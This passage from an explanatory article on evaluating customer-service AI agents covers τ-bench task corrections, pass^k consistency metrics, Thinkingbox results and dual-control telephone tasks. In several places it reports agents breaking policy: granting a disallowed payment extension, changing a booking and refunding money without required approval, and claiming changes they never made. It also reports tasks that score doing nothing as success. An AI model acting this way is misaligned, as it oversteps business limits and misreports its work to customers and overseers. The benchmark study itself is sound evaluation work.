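| GPT-5 | Cuadron and colleagues | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Cuadron and colleagues | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 63% | 77.9% | – | – |
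| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 70% | 77.4% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 70.1% | 87.8% | – | – |

The corrections raised every score and changed the order of the models. Of the three models that Cuadron and colleagues tested, GPT-5 had the lowest airline score before the corrections and the highest after them. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were level on the original tasks but ten points apart on the corrected ones. (A footnote in the system card gives Opus 4.5 an original score of 67.9% instead of 70.1%, which would make its gain larger.) A buyer comparing these models by their original airline scores could easily have picked the weaker one.

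It is less clear how much of each gain comes from removing errors. A script that names the credit card removes an ambiguity, but it may also make the task easier. Anthropic also reports its own models' results on the test it was correcting. But GPT-5's score rose sharply under corrections made by researchers at Amazon, which suggests that the errors were real and not specific to one company's models. Anthropic advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow policy.

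Some corrections to a reference solution don't affect the score. In one airline task, Cuadron and colleagues removed two flight searches and a calculation that they judged irrelevant to the request. Under a grader that compares final databases, the score stays the same because none of these steps changes the database.

Researchers at Princeton University removed doubtful tasks instead of repairing them. The *τ-bench (airline, original)* page counts 24 of the 50 tasks as having known problems, such as wrong solutions, contradictions with the policy and ambiguous descriptions. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps the other 26. This avoids arguments over the right solutions, but it leaves a small test in which each task is worth almost four percentage points. If we treat the tasks as a random sample of airline requests, the standard error is about nine points for an agent that passes 70%, compared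 with six and a half for 50 tasks.

Sierra, the company that maintains the τ-bench family, included task fixes in τ³-bench, released in March 2026. The page for its *tau2-bench* software lists more than 75 fixes to the airline, shop and banking tasks and credits the analysis by Cuadron and colleagues. The fixes removed incorrect expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions, corrected impossible constraints, and added instructions for the simulated user to follow when its first choice was unavailable.

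These repairs mostly help agents that were right but scored 0. They do much less about agents that score 1 without doing the work. Zhang and colleagues counted 23 airline tasks that reward doing nothing, and their count comes from after the repairs, because they also audited banking tasks that first appeared in the March release. A correction can also create such a task. Once Cuadron and colleagues removed the unjustified $150 certificate, the right outcome in that task was an unchanged database, which an agent can also produce by never answering the customer. Corrections had the opposite effect in at least three other airline tasks, where the original solution was to do nothing and the corrected one requires a cancellation, a change of flights or a new booking.

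## Measuring consistency over repeated attempts

Because the simulated user's wording varies between runs, an agent that handles a product return correctly once may get the same return wrong on the next attempt. Researchers therefore run each task several times. They report pass@1, the average share of attempts that succeed, and may also report pass@k and pass^k. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed, both averaged over tasks.

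pass@k comes from code generation, where a programmer can ask a model for ten versions of a function, run the unit tests on each and keep one that passes. An airline can't cancel a customer's booking ten times and keep the best result. Yao and colleagues devised pass^k for work of this kind, where the agent has to get the request right every time someone makes it. As k grows, pass@k can never fall and pass^k can never rise. At k = 1 they are the same number.

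A set of k attempts at a task counts as a success for pass^k only if every attempt succeeds. This metric is easy to confuse with the share of attempts that succeed, which is pass@1 and on average stays the same however many attempts there are. If an agent passes seven of eight attempts, the share is 87.5%, but the set counts as a failure for pass^8.

### Estimating the measures from a limited number of attempts

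Suppose a researcher runs each task n times and c of the attempts succeed. Yao and colleagues give unbiased estimators, which are formulas that come out right on average if one repeats the whole test many times:

```
pass^k = average over tasks of  C(c, k) / C(n, k)
pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of  C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, or 0 when b is larger than a. The formula for pass^k gives the fraction of all possible groups of k attempts among the n that contain only successes. The formula for pass@k gives 1 minus the fraction that contain only failures.

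Take three tasks with four attempts each, where the agent succeeds 4, 3 and 1 times:

| Task | Successes | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass@2 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.833 | 1 |

Four attempts can be paired in six ways. Task B has one failure, and three of the six pairs avoid it, so pass^2 is 0.5. Task C has one success, and three of the six pairs include it, so pass@2 is 0.5. The agent passes every task if one success in four attempts is enough, but only a third of the tasks if all four attempts must succeed.

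A simpler estimator of pass^k raises each task's observed success rate to the power k. It tends to overestimate pass^k when there are few attempts. For pass^4, it gives 0.75⁴, or 0.316, on task B and raises the average over the three tasks from 0.333 to 0.440. Li and colleagues still used it for Thinkingbox because the unbiased estimate is 0 for any task with fewer than k successes, so it barely distinguishes weak models from one another.

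### What a high pass^k reveals

If an agent has a chance θ of passing a task, it passes all k independent attempts with probability θ^k, and pass^k is the average of θ^k over the tasks. By Jensen's inequality, this average is at least pass^1 raised to the power k. For k above 1, the two are equal only if the agent has the same chance of passing every task.

If an agent succeeds on one task 90% of the time and on another 10% of the time, its pass^1 is 50% and its pass^2 is the average of 81% and 1%, which is 41%. If it succeeded on each task 50% of the time, pass^1 would still be 50%, but pass^2 would be 25%. The difference of 0.16 between the two pass^2 values equals the variance of the success rates in the first case. For larger k, the difference is no longer simply the variance, but it still arises only because success rates differ between tasks.

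Two agents with the same pass@1 can therefore differ greatly in consistency. An agent that passes the same half of the tasks every time and always fails the rest has a pass@1 and a pass^20 of 50%. An agent with an even chance of passing any task on each attempt also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its chance of passing a given task twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

(The inequality applies to the true success rates. Estimates from a few attempts can break it: an agent that passes every task on exactly two of four attempts has an estimated pass^2 of 0.167, below the 0.25 that the formula sets as a minimum.)

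### GPT-4o on τ-bench in 2024

When Yao and colleagues introduced the measure, GPT-4o's pass^1 on the shop tasks was about 61% and its pass^8 was a little under 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. So GPT-4o could do some of the shop tasks reliably, but far fewer than 61% of them. The other models had lower average scores on the shop tasks, with GPT-4 Turbo at 57.7%, Claude 3 Opus at 44.2% and GPT-3.5 Turbo at 20%.

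Some of the drop from pass^1 to pass^8 probably came from the ambiguous scripts that Cuadron and colleagues later found, because an ambiguous task lowers pass^8 far more than pass^1. If an ambiguity makes an otherwise perfect agent fail half its attempts at a task, the agent has only a 0.4% chance of passing eight in a row.

Yao and colleagues attributed 36 failed shop episodes to the GPT-4o agent. In about 55% of them, the agent gave a tool the wrong input or gave the customer wrong information, such as an incorrect total price. In another 25%, it chose the wrong kind of action, usually because it had overlooked a rule. In the remaining 19%, it completed only part of the request. For example, one customer wanted to correct the address on all of their orders, and the agent stopped after checking one.

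To see how much the agents used the policy, Yao and colleagues removed it from the prompt. GPT-4o's score fell by 22.4 points on the airline tasks but by only 4.4 points on the shop tasks, where common sense covers most of the rules. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell by only 1.2 points on the airline tasks, which suggests that it had hardly been following the airline's rules.

### Twenty attempts at 507 business tasks

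Thinkingbox, which Li and colleagues released in August 2026, provides much more data on repetition. Its 507 tasks cover retail (98), hotels (104), car insurance (100), staff IT support at an online bank (104) and IT and HR support at a consulting firm (101). Li and colleagues ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task, or 10,140 attempts per model, and GPT-5.4-mini simulated the user throughout. On 30 tasks, a language model checks the agent's last message as well as the usual comparison of databases being made. Attempts that ended in a technical error counted as failures.

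The table shows seven of the models. "Published pass^20" is the figure in the paper, and "passed all 20" is a plain count.

| Model | pass@1 | Published pass^20 | Passed all 20 | pass@20 | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 241 tasks | 79.09% | 106 tasks |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 30.62% | 128 | 91.12% | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 22.00% | 82 | 86.79% | 67 |
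| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 25.36% | 102 | 88.56% | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | 231 | 71.01% | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 68 | 93.89% | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | 38 | 89.35% | 54 |

The published pass^20 figures are not quite comparable, because most come from the simpler estimator and are too high. Kimi-K3 passed 68 of the 507 tasks on all 20 attempts, which is 13.4% rather than the published 17.60%. Qwen3.8-27B passed 38, which is 7.5% rather than the published 10.93%. Claude Opus 5's published 47.53% is exactly 241 out of 507, so it appears to be the plain count. Its lead over the other models is therefore slightly larger than the published figures suggest.

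If Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of passing each task on any attempt, it would pass a given task twenty times in a row only about 0.03% of the time. It actually did so on 241 of the 507 tasks, because its successes are concentrated in tasks that it always or nearly always solves. It never passed 106 tasks, which account for about 62% of its failures, and it succeeded on about 60% of attempts at the other 160. At least 75 of the 106 tasks are solvable, since Kimi-K3 solved all but 31 of the 507 tasks at least once.

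Qwen3.8-27B shows the opposite pattern. It solved 453 tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but 78% of its failures were on tasks it sometimes passed, so most of its failures came from inconsistency rather than inability.

Models also rank differently by average pass rate than by the number of tasks they pass on every attempt. Opus 5 (95% interval 62.8% to 70.2%) and GPT-5.4 (62.2% to 68.5%) are too close on pass@1 to separate, but Opus 5 passed almost twice as many tasks on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra has a lower pass@1 than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but passed more than twice as many tasks on every attempt. Claude Opus 5.5, which Microsoft's researchers added to the comparison in October, scored 67.16% on pass@1 and also passed 241 tasks on every attempt, according to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum.

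An overall score can also hide large differences between types of business. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 69% of its attempts in retail and 8% in car insurance. Even Opus 5's pass rate ranged from 81% in retail to 50% in hotels.

Li and colleagues ran eight of the same models on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems with no user and no database. GPT-5.4 solved 97.0% of these at least once in five attempts and 88.4% on all five, a gap of about 9 points, compared with 60 points on Thinkingbox. The comparison is loose because a model has fewer chances to fail in five attempts than in twenty, and because these models can solve nearly all the programming problems. Still, a model can be consistent at programming without being consistent at the business tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93.9% of the programming problems on all five attempts but passed only 14% of the business tasks on all twenty.

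### What pass^k means for a business

A company that serves each customer once will see an average failure rate of 1 minus pass@1, whatever the pass^k. On tasks like these, about 34 of every 100 conversations would fail with Opus 5 and 35 with GPT-5.4. The difference in pass^20 affects what the company can do about the failures. If it can recognise the kinds of request that Opus 5 always gets right, it can leave those to the agent and send the others to staff. Kimi-K3's failures are spread over many more tasks, so this approach would leave it few requests to handle.

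Twenty successes in twenty attempts are still limited evidence about any one task. An agent with a true success rate of 95% passes all twenty attempts 36% of the time. The one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 14%, which would be too high for most refunds or claims.

### Failed attempts that look finished

Li and colleagues sorted failed attempts into four types. On average, 79.9% involved a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search from which the agent didn't recover. In 10.3% the agent wrote something wrong to the database, in 7.0% it left the user's request unresolved, and in 2.9% it never made the necessary write.

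In one tool failure, a bank employee named Daniel Wright has read-only access to an internal system and wants write access. The policy requires the agent to treat a change of access level as a new access request. The agent tries to grant the access directly, gets an error because Daniel already has access to the application, and does not recover from the error.

These percentages understate how common wrong records were, because a program assigned each failure to the first type that fitted and checked for tool problems first. If an agent failed to recover from a tool error and then changed the wrong booking, the attempt counted as a tool problem. In a direct comparison of the databases, 99% of the failed attempts ended with the wrong contents, and 43% ended with a change or record that should not have been there.

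Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failures by 12 models, most of which would have looked fine to someone reading only the agent's last message. In 85% of them, the agent closed the conversation normally with a final answer and no open question. In 81%, it had also made at least one write, and in 67%, its last tool call had also returned no explicit error.

In one car-insurance task, Maria, a customer, asks for more time to pay a $210 bill. Her record shows two payment arrangements in the past twelve months, the maximum for her type of customer. The agent grants a third, marks her support ticket as solved and tells her the new due date. Every write goes through without an error, and Maria has no reason to complain. An agent can also report a change it hasn't made. In *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a follow-up by two of the original paper's authors, an agent tells a traveller that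 it has added a request for a quiet room, but the field for special requests is still empty.

Thinkingbox catches both errors because it checks the records. It is worse at catching an agent that does the right thing but describes it wrongly, because 477 of the 507 tasks don't check what the agent tells the user. Its pass rates therefore measure how often the records are correct, and the rate of fully correct conversations may be lower.

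### The price of dependable work

The follow-up also points out that the model with the lowest cost per successful attempt does not have the lowest cost per task passed all 20 times. Li and colleagues estimated the cost of all 10,140 attempts for each model at September 2026 prices, then divided that total by the number of successful attempts and, separately, by the number of such tasks.

| Model | Total | Per successful attempt | Per task passed all 20 times |
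|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $800 | $0.127 | $9.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | $870 | $0.131 | $6.80 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | $926 | $0.177 | $24.36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,721 | $0.291 | $7.45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $3,206 | $0.475 | $13.30 |

GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest cost per success but only the third-lowest cost per dependable task, behind GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra. The last column shows the cost of testing, which depends on the choice of 20 attempts. A single Opus 5 attempt costs about 32 cents on average, so a company wouldn't pay $13.30 each time the model completed one of its dependable tasks.

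The estimates also leave out the cost of fixing mistakes, which could easily matter more than the price of the model. Opus 5 costs about 24 cents more per attempt than GPT-5.6 Sol and fails 4.6 percentage points less often, so on these figures it is the better buy if a failure costs the company more than about $5 on average. Compared with GPT-5.4, the threshold is about $20, but this is uncertain because the two models' average success rates are so close.

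### Training an agent to repeat its successes

Because the grader returns 1 or 0 without human help, its score can also serve as a reward for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a reward. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B this way on 187 tasks from outside the benchmark. At each step the model tried 18 tasks eight times each, and the training reinforced the attempts that did better than others at the same task. The model learns nothing by this method from tasks it always passes or always fails, so the researchers mostly chose tasks with mixed results.

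After 50 training steps, pass@1 on the benchmark rose from 51.70% to 60.78%, and the number of tasks the model passed all 20 times rose from 38 to 107. Kundu and Milletari describe a traveller who wants to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room. The company's policy requires a manager's approval first. The original model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunded money and told the traveller everything was done. The trained model left the booking and the payments alone in all 20 attempts. PyTorchKR reports that the other records were also correct in 19 of them.

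The number of tasks that the model passed at least once fell from 453 to 446. The researchers see this as a sign of *sharpening*, in which training shifts the model towards methods that already worked and away from unusual ones that succeeded only occasionally. The loss of seven tasks could be chance, but the total didn't grow even though the number of tasks the model passed dependably nearly tripled. This is a good trade for customer service, where an agent that handles a refund correctly only once in twenty attempts is of little use.

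It is less clear how far the improvement would carry over to a new kind of business. According to PyTorchKR, the researchers' post on the training described the benchmark as coming from different domains than the training tasks, but the notes published with the code described the domains as the same. The 187 tasks are not public, so outsiders can't check which description is right. The trained model also remains well behind Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which passed more than twice as many tasks every time.

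### Does reliability rise with capability?

Repeating the same task tests only one part of what engineers mean by reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Princeton University, draws on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to define twelve measures of reliability in four groups.

| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
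| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use similar actions, take them in a similar order, and cost similar amounts |
| Robustness | How much of its accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change, or the request has different wording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
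| Safety | How often the agent breaks a constraint, and how serious the breaches are |

Their measure of consistent outcomes treats success and failure alike:

```
outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²
```

Here *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if it passes exactly half the time. The three tasks in the worked example score 1, 0.25 and 0.25, for an average of 0.5. An agent that fails every task gets a perfect consistency score, but its pass^k is 0. On Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 4.6 had the same outcome on all 20 attempts for 58% of the tasks, mostly because it never passed 222 of them. Kimi-K3 had the same outcome on every attempt for only 20% of the tasks, but its pass@1 was far higher.

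Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave out safety because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score well.

One paper tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. The overall reliability score hardly rose over 24 months of releases, and models from the leading developers scored close together, which the paper describes as an industry-wide plateau. It also argues that reliability is independent of capability, so developers have to measure it separately.

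Outcome consistency becomes less independent of pass@1 as pass@1 approaches 100%. An agent with a pass@1 of 50% can have any outcome consistency from 0 to 1, but one with a pass@1 of 95% can't score below 0.81, because it fails too rarely for its outcomes to vary more. The leading models on Thinkingbox have a pass@1 of 50% to 67%, so outcome consistency can still vary widely at a given pass@1.

The Thinkingbox results support measuring consistency separately, but they fit poorly with a plateau. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, pass@1 fell by 7 points while the number of tasks passed on all 20 attempts rose from 128 to 231. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both figures fell. Moonshot's Kimi models went from 16 such tasks with K2.6 to 68 with K3. Passing every attempt is a narrower test than the twelve measures, so these gains don't refute the February finding. They show that some models released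 since then are much better than their predecessors at repeating a success, though newer models don't always improve.

### What repeated runs leave out

Repeated attempts at a task differ only in how the messages are sampled, so twenty attempts don't represent twenty different customers. An agent with a high pass^20 can handle twenty versions of one conversation with the same cooperative person. It might do worse if that person were angry or misremembered the order number, or even if a different model played the user. The score also doesn't cover situations in which both the agent and the user have tools, where pass@1 drops.

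More attempts also do little to make up for a small number of tasks. The uncertainty in pass@1 has two sources:

```
variance of pass@1 = (variance between tasks + average of θ(1 − θ)/N) / number of tasks
```

θ is the agent's success rate on a task and N is the number of attempts at each. Raising N shrinks only the second term, which is already tiny at 20 attempts. For Opus 5 it accounts for at most about 2% of the variance. Almost all the rest depends on which tasks happen to be in the test, and only more tasks can reduce it.

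With 507 tasks, the 95% interval for Opus 5's pass^20 is 43% to 52%. With 50 tasks of the same kind, the number in τ-bench's airline domain, the interval would be about 34% to 61%. It would then overlap with the interval for GPT-5.4, even though Opus 5's pass^20 on the full set is 17 points higher.

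## Errors of coordination between agent and user

The telephone-support tasks in τ²-bench (Barres et al., released in 2025 and published at ICML in 2026) have *dual control*, which means that the agent and the user each have their own tools and act on a shared world. For example, when a customer's phone has no signal, the agent can look up the account and lift a suspension, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode or reinsert the SIM card.

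The agent has 13 tools for the company's records, six of which can make changes. For example, it can send the customer a payment request or add data to a plan. The simulated caller has a mock phone and 30 tools, half for reading and half for making changes. Most represent things a person might do with a phone, such as restarting it or looking at the status bar. The agent can't call these tools or see their results, so it has to ask the caller to act and then rely on what the caller reports.

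The caller should be able to act but not to solve the problem alone, so Barres and colleagues instruct the simulator to use a tool only when the agent asks for it. If the agent asks for several actions at once, the simulator should reply that it can do only one at a time. It must also base its reports on what the phone tools return, such as "Airplane Mode is now OFF", instead of inventing results.

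### A fault that needs both sides

Suppose that John Smith, the caller in the benchmark's published examples, is travelling abroad and has no mobile data. Two settings control roaming, the use of a network outside his home area, and both are off. Only John can change the one on his phone, and only the agent can change the one in the company's record of his line.

The agent asks John for his phone number and looks up his account, which has three lines. It asks him to check his network status, and he reports that data roaming is off. He turns it on at the agent's request but still has no connection, because the company's record blocks roaming. The agent retrieves the record for the line with John's number, finds the block, and changes the record to allow roaming, which the policy permits at no cost. The phone can now connect, and John confirms this by running a speed test.

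Neither change would have been enough on its own. The agent also has to pick the right line. In the published record, John's number belongs to the second of the three lines, and roaming is off on the first. An agent that looked only at the first line could easily mistake that for the fault, enable roaming there, and leave John without a connection.

### The formal model

Barres and colleagues describe such an episode as a *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. It extends the model of τ-bench to two decision-makers, each of whom chooses actions from a partial view of the situation:

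```
(S, {A_i}, {O_i}, T, R, U, M)        i = agent, user

S = S_agent × S_user × S_history
T: S × A → S × O
R: S → [0, 1]
```

The state *S* combines the company's records (*S_agent*), the condition of the phone (*S_user*) and a log of everything that has happened so far (*S_history*). *A_i* is the set of actions player *i* can take, which are calling one of its own tools or sending a message, and *M* is the set of possible messages. *O_i* is the set of things player *i* can observe, which are the results of its own tool calls and messages from the other player. The transition function *T* takes the current state and an action and gives the next state and an observation. *U* contains the instructions, which are the caller's script and the agent's policy. The reward *R* depends on the state and is the same for both players.

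At each turn, only one player acts and only one receives an observation. In the roaming example, the agent's write to the company's records also changes what the phone can do, but John notices nothing until he looks at his phone. The agent knows about the phone only through John's messages, which may be incomplete or wrong, so it doesn't learn that he has changed his setting unless he reports it.

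The benchmark tests only the agent, although the agent and the simulated user are formally equal players. The simulated user has an easier task because it follows instructions and doesn't have to work out what is wrong with the phone.

### How a program generates the tasks

Instead of writing each telephone task by hand, Barres and colleagues wrote a set of single faults and had a program combine them. Each fault comes with three kinds of function:

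- An *initialization function* creates the fault. For example, `set_airplane_mode(True)` puts the phone into airplane mode.
- A *solution function* repairs it with a tool that the agent or the caller has. Here the caller has to use `toggle_airplane_mode()`.
- An *assertion function* is the status assertion that grades the repair, here `assert_service_status("connected")`.

The faults fall into 15 groups, and faults that are mutually exclusive or alternatives to one another belong to the same group. The program builds a task by taking at most one fault from each group and combining their functions. It then runs the solution to check that every assertion is true at the end and that the problem persists until the last step. A task with five faults therefore can't pass after only four repairs.

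This produced 2,285 tasks, of which Barres and colleagues use 114, chosen to balance the type of problem and the number of faults, which ranges from two to nine. In 29 tasks the phone has no service, in 36 the mobile data is missing or slow, and in 49 the caller can't send picture messages. Picture messages need mobile data, and mobile data needs a signal, so the later types can include the faults of the earlier ones. The average number of actions needed rises from 2.3 for lost service to 4.3 for mobile data and 6.0 for picture messages, with a maximum of 12.

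Cuadron and colleagues found errors in the hand-written tasks, including some wrong reference solutions. Generating tasks with a program that runs every reference solution rules out this source of error, but the tasks are less varied. However many the program generates, they all combine faults from the same 15 groups, and the policy explains how to repair these faults. An agent that handles each fault well should be able to handle most combinations.

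### With a caller, without one, and with the solution supplied

In 2025, gpt-4.1 had a pass@1 of 34% on the telephone tasks, compared with 74% on the shop tasks and 56% on the airline tasks. On the telephone tasks, o4-mini scored 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. Their pass^k fell faster on the telephone tasks than on the airline tasks as k grew. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) reports that pass^k fell from 0.722 at k = 1 to 0.596 at k = 5 on security tasks with dual control.

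To find out why the telephone tasks were so hard, Barres and colleagues ran gpt-4.1 and o4-mini under two further conditions. In *no-user mode*, there is no caller. The agent receives a written ticket describing the problem and controls the phone's tools as well as its own. In *Oracle Plan*, the caller is still there, but the agent receives the complete sequence of tool calls that solves the task, including the caller's.

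Pass@1 fell by 18 points for gpt-4.1 and 25 points for o4-mini when they had to guide a caller instead of working in no-user mode. Their scores in no-user mode must therefore have been about 52% and 67%. With 114 tasks and four attempts at each, differences of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. Supplying the plan also raised both models' scores, o4-mini's more than gpt-4.1's.

Barres and colleagues conclude that communication and coordination are a critical bottleneck. Their figures partly support this. Removing the user eliminated a little over a quarter of gpt-4.1's failures and about two-fifths of o4-mini's. The rest remained when the agent worked alone with every tool.

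### Task length, policy wording and persona

Scores fell steeply as the number of required actions grew. With a caller, both models scored close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. They did better overall in no-user mode, but the advantage shrank from 30–40 points on short tasks to less than 20 on long ones. Barres and colleagues take this as a hint that communication isn't the only bottleneck on long tasks. That is a fair reading, but the smaller gap doesn't show that callers matter less in a long repair. Once the score with a caller is near zero, the gap can't be larger than the no-user score, which was itself low.

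The wording of the policy made a smaller difference. The original policy explains each possible fault and its remedy. Barres and colleagues also wrote a version that lists the steps for each type of problem in order. This version slightly improved scores both with a caller and in no-user mode, but it lowered them when the agent already had the solution plan. The researchers suspect that the two sets of directions confused the models, but they did not test this.

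Some callers also had a described personality. The "easy" caller is a patient 41-year-old office administrator who reports back on each instruction. The "hard" caller is a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered, shares information only when asked, and worries that restarting her phone will delete photos of her grandchildren. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. But they did no better, and sometimes worse, with callers who had no described personality than with the librarian, which is hard to explain if personality made the difference.

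The design of the comparison may be the reason. Each task received one persona at random, so the three groups contain different tasks, with about 38 in each. Groups that small could easily differ by ten points by chance. A better comparison would give the same tasks to every persona.

Even the simulated librarian is easier to help than a real person with her difficulties. In an article on the benchmark, Barres and colleagues write that an agent can't just tell someone to turn on data roaming but must make sure the person knows how to find the setting. In the test itself, the librarian turns on roaming with a single tool call, so she may be anxious but never has trouble finding the setting. The paper acknowledges that the benchmark doesn't explicitly model the gap between an expert and a novice.

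### What else changes in no-user mode

The drop of 18 to 25 points is not a pure measure of poor communication, because no-user mode changes several things at once.

| | With a caller | No-user mode |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the problem | The caller gives it in conversation | A ticket gives the caller's name, number and problem, and what would count as solved |
| State of the phone | The agent knows what the caller reports | The agent reads the full output of every phone tool |
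| Changes to the phone | The caller makes them one at a time, on request | The agent makes them directly |
| Policy | Tells the agent to guide the user | Tells the agent to perform the action |
| Mistakes by the simulator | Possible | Impossible |

Two transcripts of the same task show the effect of partial information. John's phone has no service because it is in airplane mode and its SIM card is not properly seated. Both runs succeed using the same four operations on the phone: reading the network status, turning off airplane mode, checking the SIM card and reseating it. In no-user mode, the agent sees both faults when it first reads the network status. With a caller, the agent asks whether airplane mode is on and whether there are any signal bars. John's phone tool returns the same full list, including the line "SIM Card Status: invalid", but he mentions only the two things the agent asked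 about. The agent learns about the SIM card two exchanges later, after turning off airplane mode fails to restore the signal.

The agent did nothing wrong here. It asked sensible questions and the caller answered them. But it needed more steps, and had more opportunities to stop too soon, only because the information was on the caller's screen.

Simulator errors account for another part of the drop. Annotators found a critical simulator error in 3 of 50 telephone conversations with gpt-4.1 in both roles. If that sample is typical and those episodes would otherwise have succeeded, simulator errors explain about 6 points of gpt-4.1's 18-point drop.

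A more precise experiment would change one condition at a time. For instance, it could let the agent see the phone's screen but leave the caller to press the buttons. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (Hsu and Lu, 2026) came closer to this with three versions of 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks. In the first, the agent used the shop's fifteen tools directly. In the second, a single colleague had all the tools, and the agent had to ask that colleague for everything. In the third, six colleagues each had some of the tools, and the agent had to find out who could do what. The simulated customer and the grading were the same throughout.

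Hsu and Lu tested four OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, three times on each task. All four did worse with six colleagues than with Vega alone, and for two of them the 95% interval for the drop excluded zero. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest with the six colleagues, at 65%. This was 11 points below its score with Vega, but the 95% interval for that drop included zero. The customer was the same in both versions, so a difficult customer can't explain the drop. But the six colleagues differed from Vega in several ways. They did not announce what they could do, they refused requests outside their own area, and, unlike people in a real office, they never referred the agent to the right person.

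### Telephone-support scores since 2025

The scores from 2025 are out of date. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a leaderboard of 30 models, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% on the telecom tasks and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. The summary that Barres and colleagues published with the ICML 2026 version of their paper still gives 34–49% as the range for the best current assistants, but that range applies only to the models they tested in 2025.

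The published no-user comparison covers only gpt-4.1 and o4-mini. Repeating it on these tasks with the newest models would reveal little, because no-user scores cannot exceed 100%. If Opus 4.6 solves 99.3% of the tasks while guiding a user, removing the user could raise its score by at most 0.7 points.

However, the near-perfect scores depend on the simulated user's persona. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for personas that particular agents handle poorly. A language model read an agent's conversations with a simulated user, looked for a weakness, and rewrote the user's persona to exploit it. The researchers kept a new persona only if the agent did worse with it and the simulated user rarely made the task invalid. They then tested the final persona on tasks not used in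 the search and excluded any conversation in which the user had made the task invalid.

With the default caller, GPT-5.4 scored 81.5% on the held-out telephone tasks. With the persona from the search, it scored 56.2%, and the share of tasks it passed on all three attempts halved from 70.4% to 35.2%. The researchers repeated the search for six other agents, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2. Across all seven agents, the harder caller lowered telephone scores by 13 to 39.5 points.

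This compares personas on the same tasks, which the 2025 comparison did not. It doesn't estimate how the agents would do with ordinary customers, since each persona is the worst the search found for one agent. But even with the default caller, GPT-5.4 scored 81.5%, 17 points below its leaderboard score. Xie and colleagues used a later version of the benchmark, only part of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 itself as the caller, any of which could explain the gap. A score of 99% seems to measure how well an agent does with a particular caller more than how well it would do in telephone support generally.

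### Information revealed piece by piece

A user can make a task harder just by explaining it a little at a time. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting tasks that language models normally receive in one message into pieces they call *shards*. In one school arithmetic problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long it will take him to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds at most one fact per message.

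If the user doesn't mention the melting until the last message, a model that answers too early will divide 60 by 20 and reply "three hours". But eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. To get this right, the model has to abandon an answer it has already given.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task: Python functions, database queries, tool calls, arithmetic, table captions and summaries. They ran each of roughly 600 tasks ten times per condition, for more than 200,000 conversations. On average the models scored 90% when they received the whole task at once and 65% when it arrived in pieces. The paper also gives an average loss of 39%, more than the 28% implied by these two scores, probably because it averages the losses differently. Scores fell even when the task came in only two parts.

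Two features of the experiment make other explanations less likely. In a control condition, the models received all the pieces as a list in a single message, to check whether the rewording alone had made the tasks harder. The scoring also favoured the split version, because a model could attempt an answer after every message and received credit for its best one, while in the single-message version it had only one attempt.

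The researchers attribute the loss to the models writing overly long replies, proposing complete solutions too early, filling in missing details with wrong assumptions, and then relying too much on their own earlier answers.

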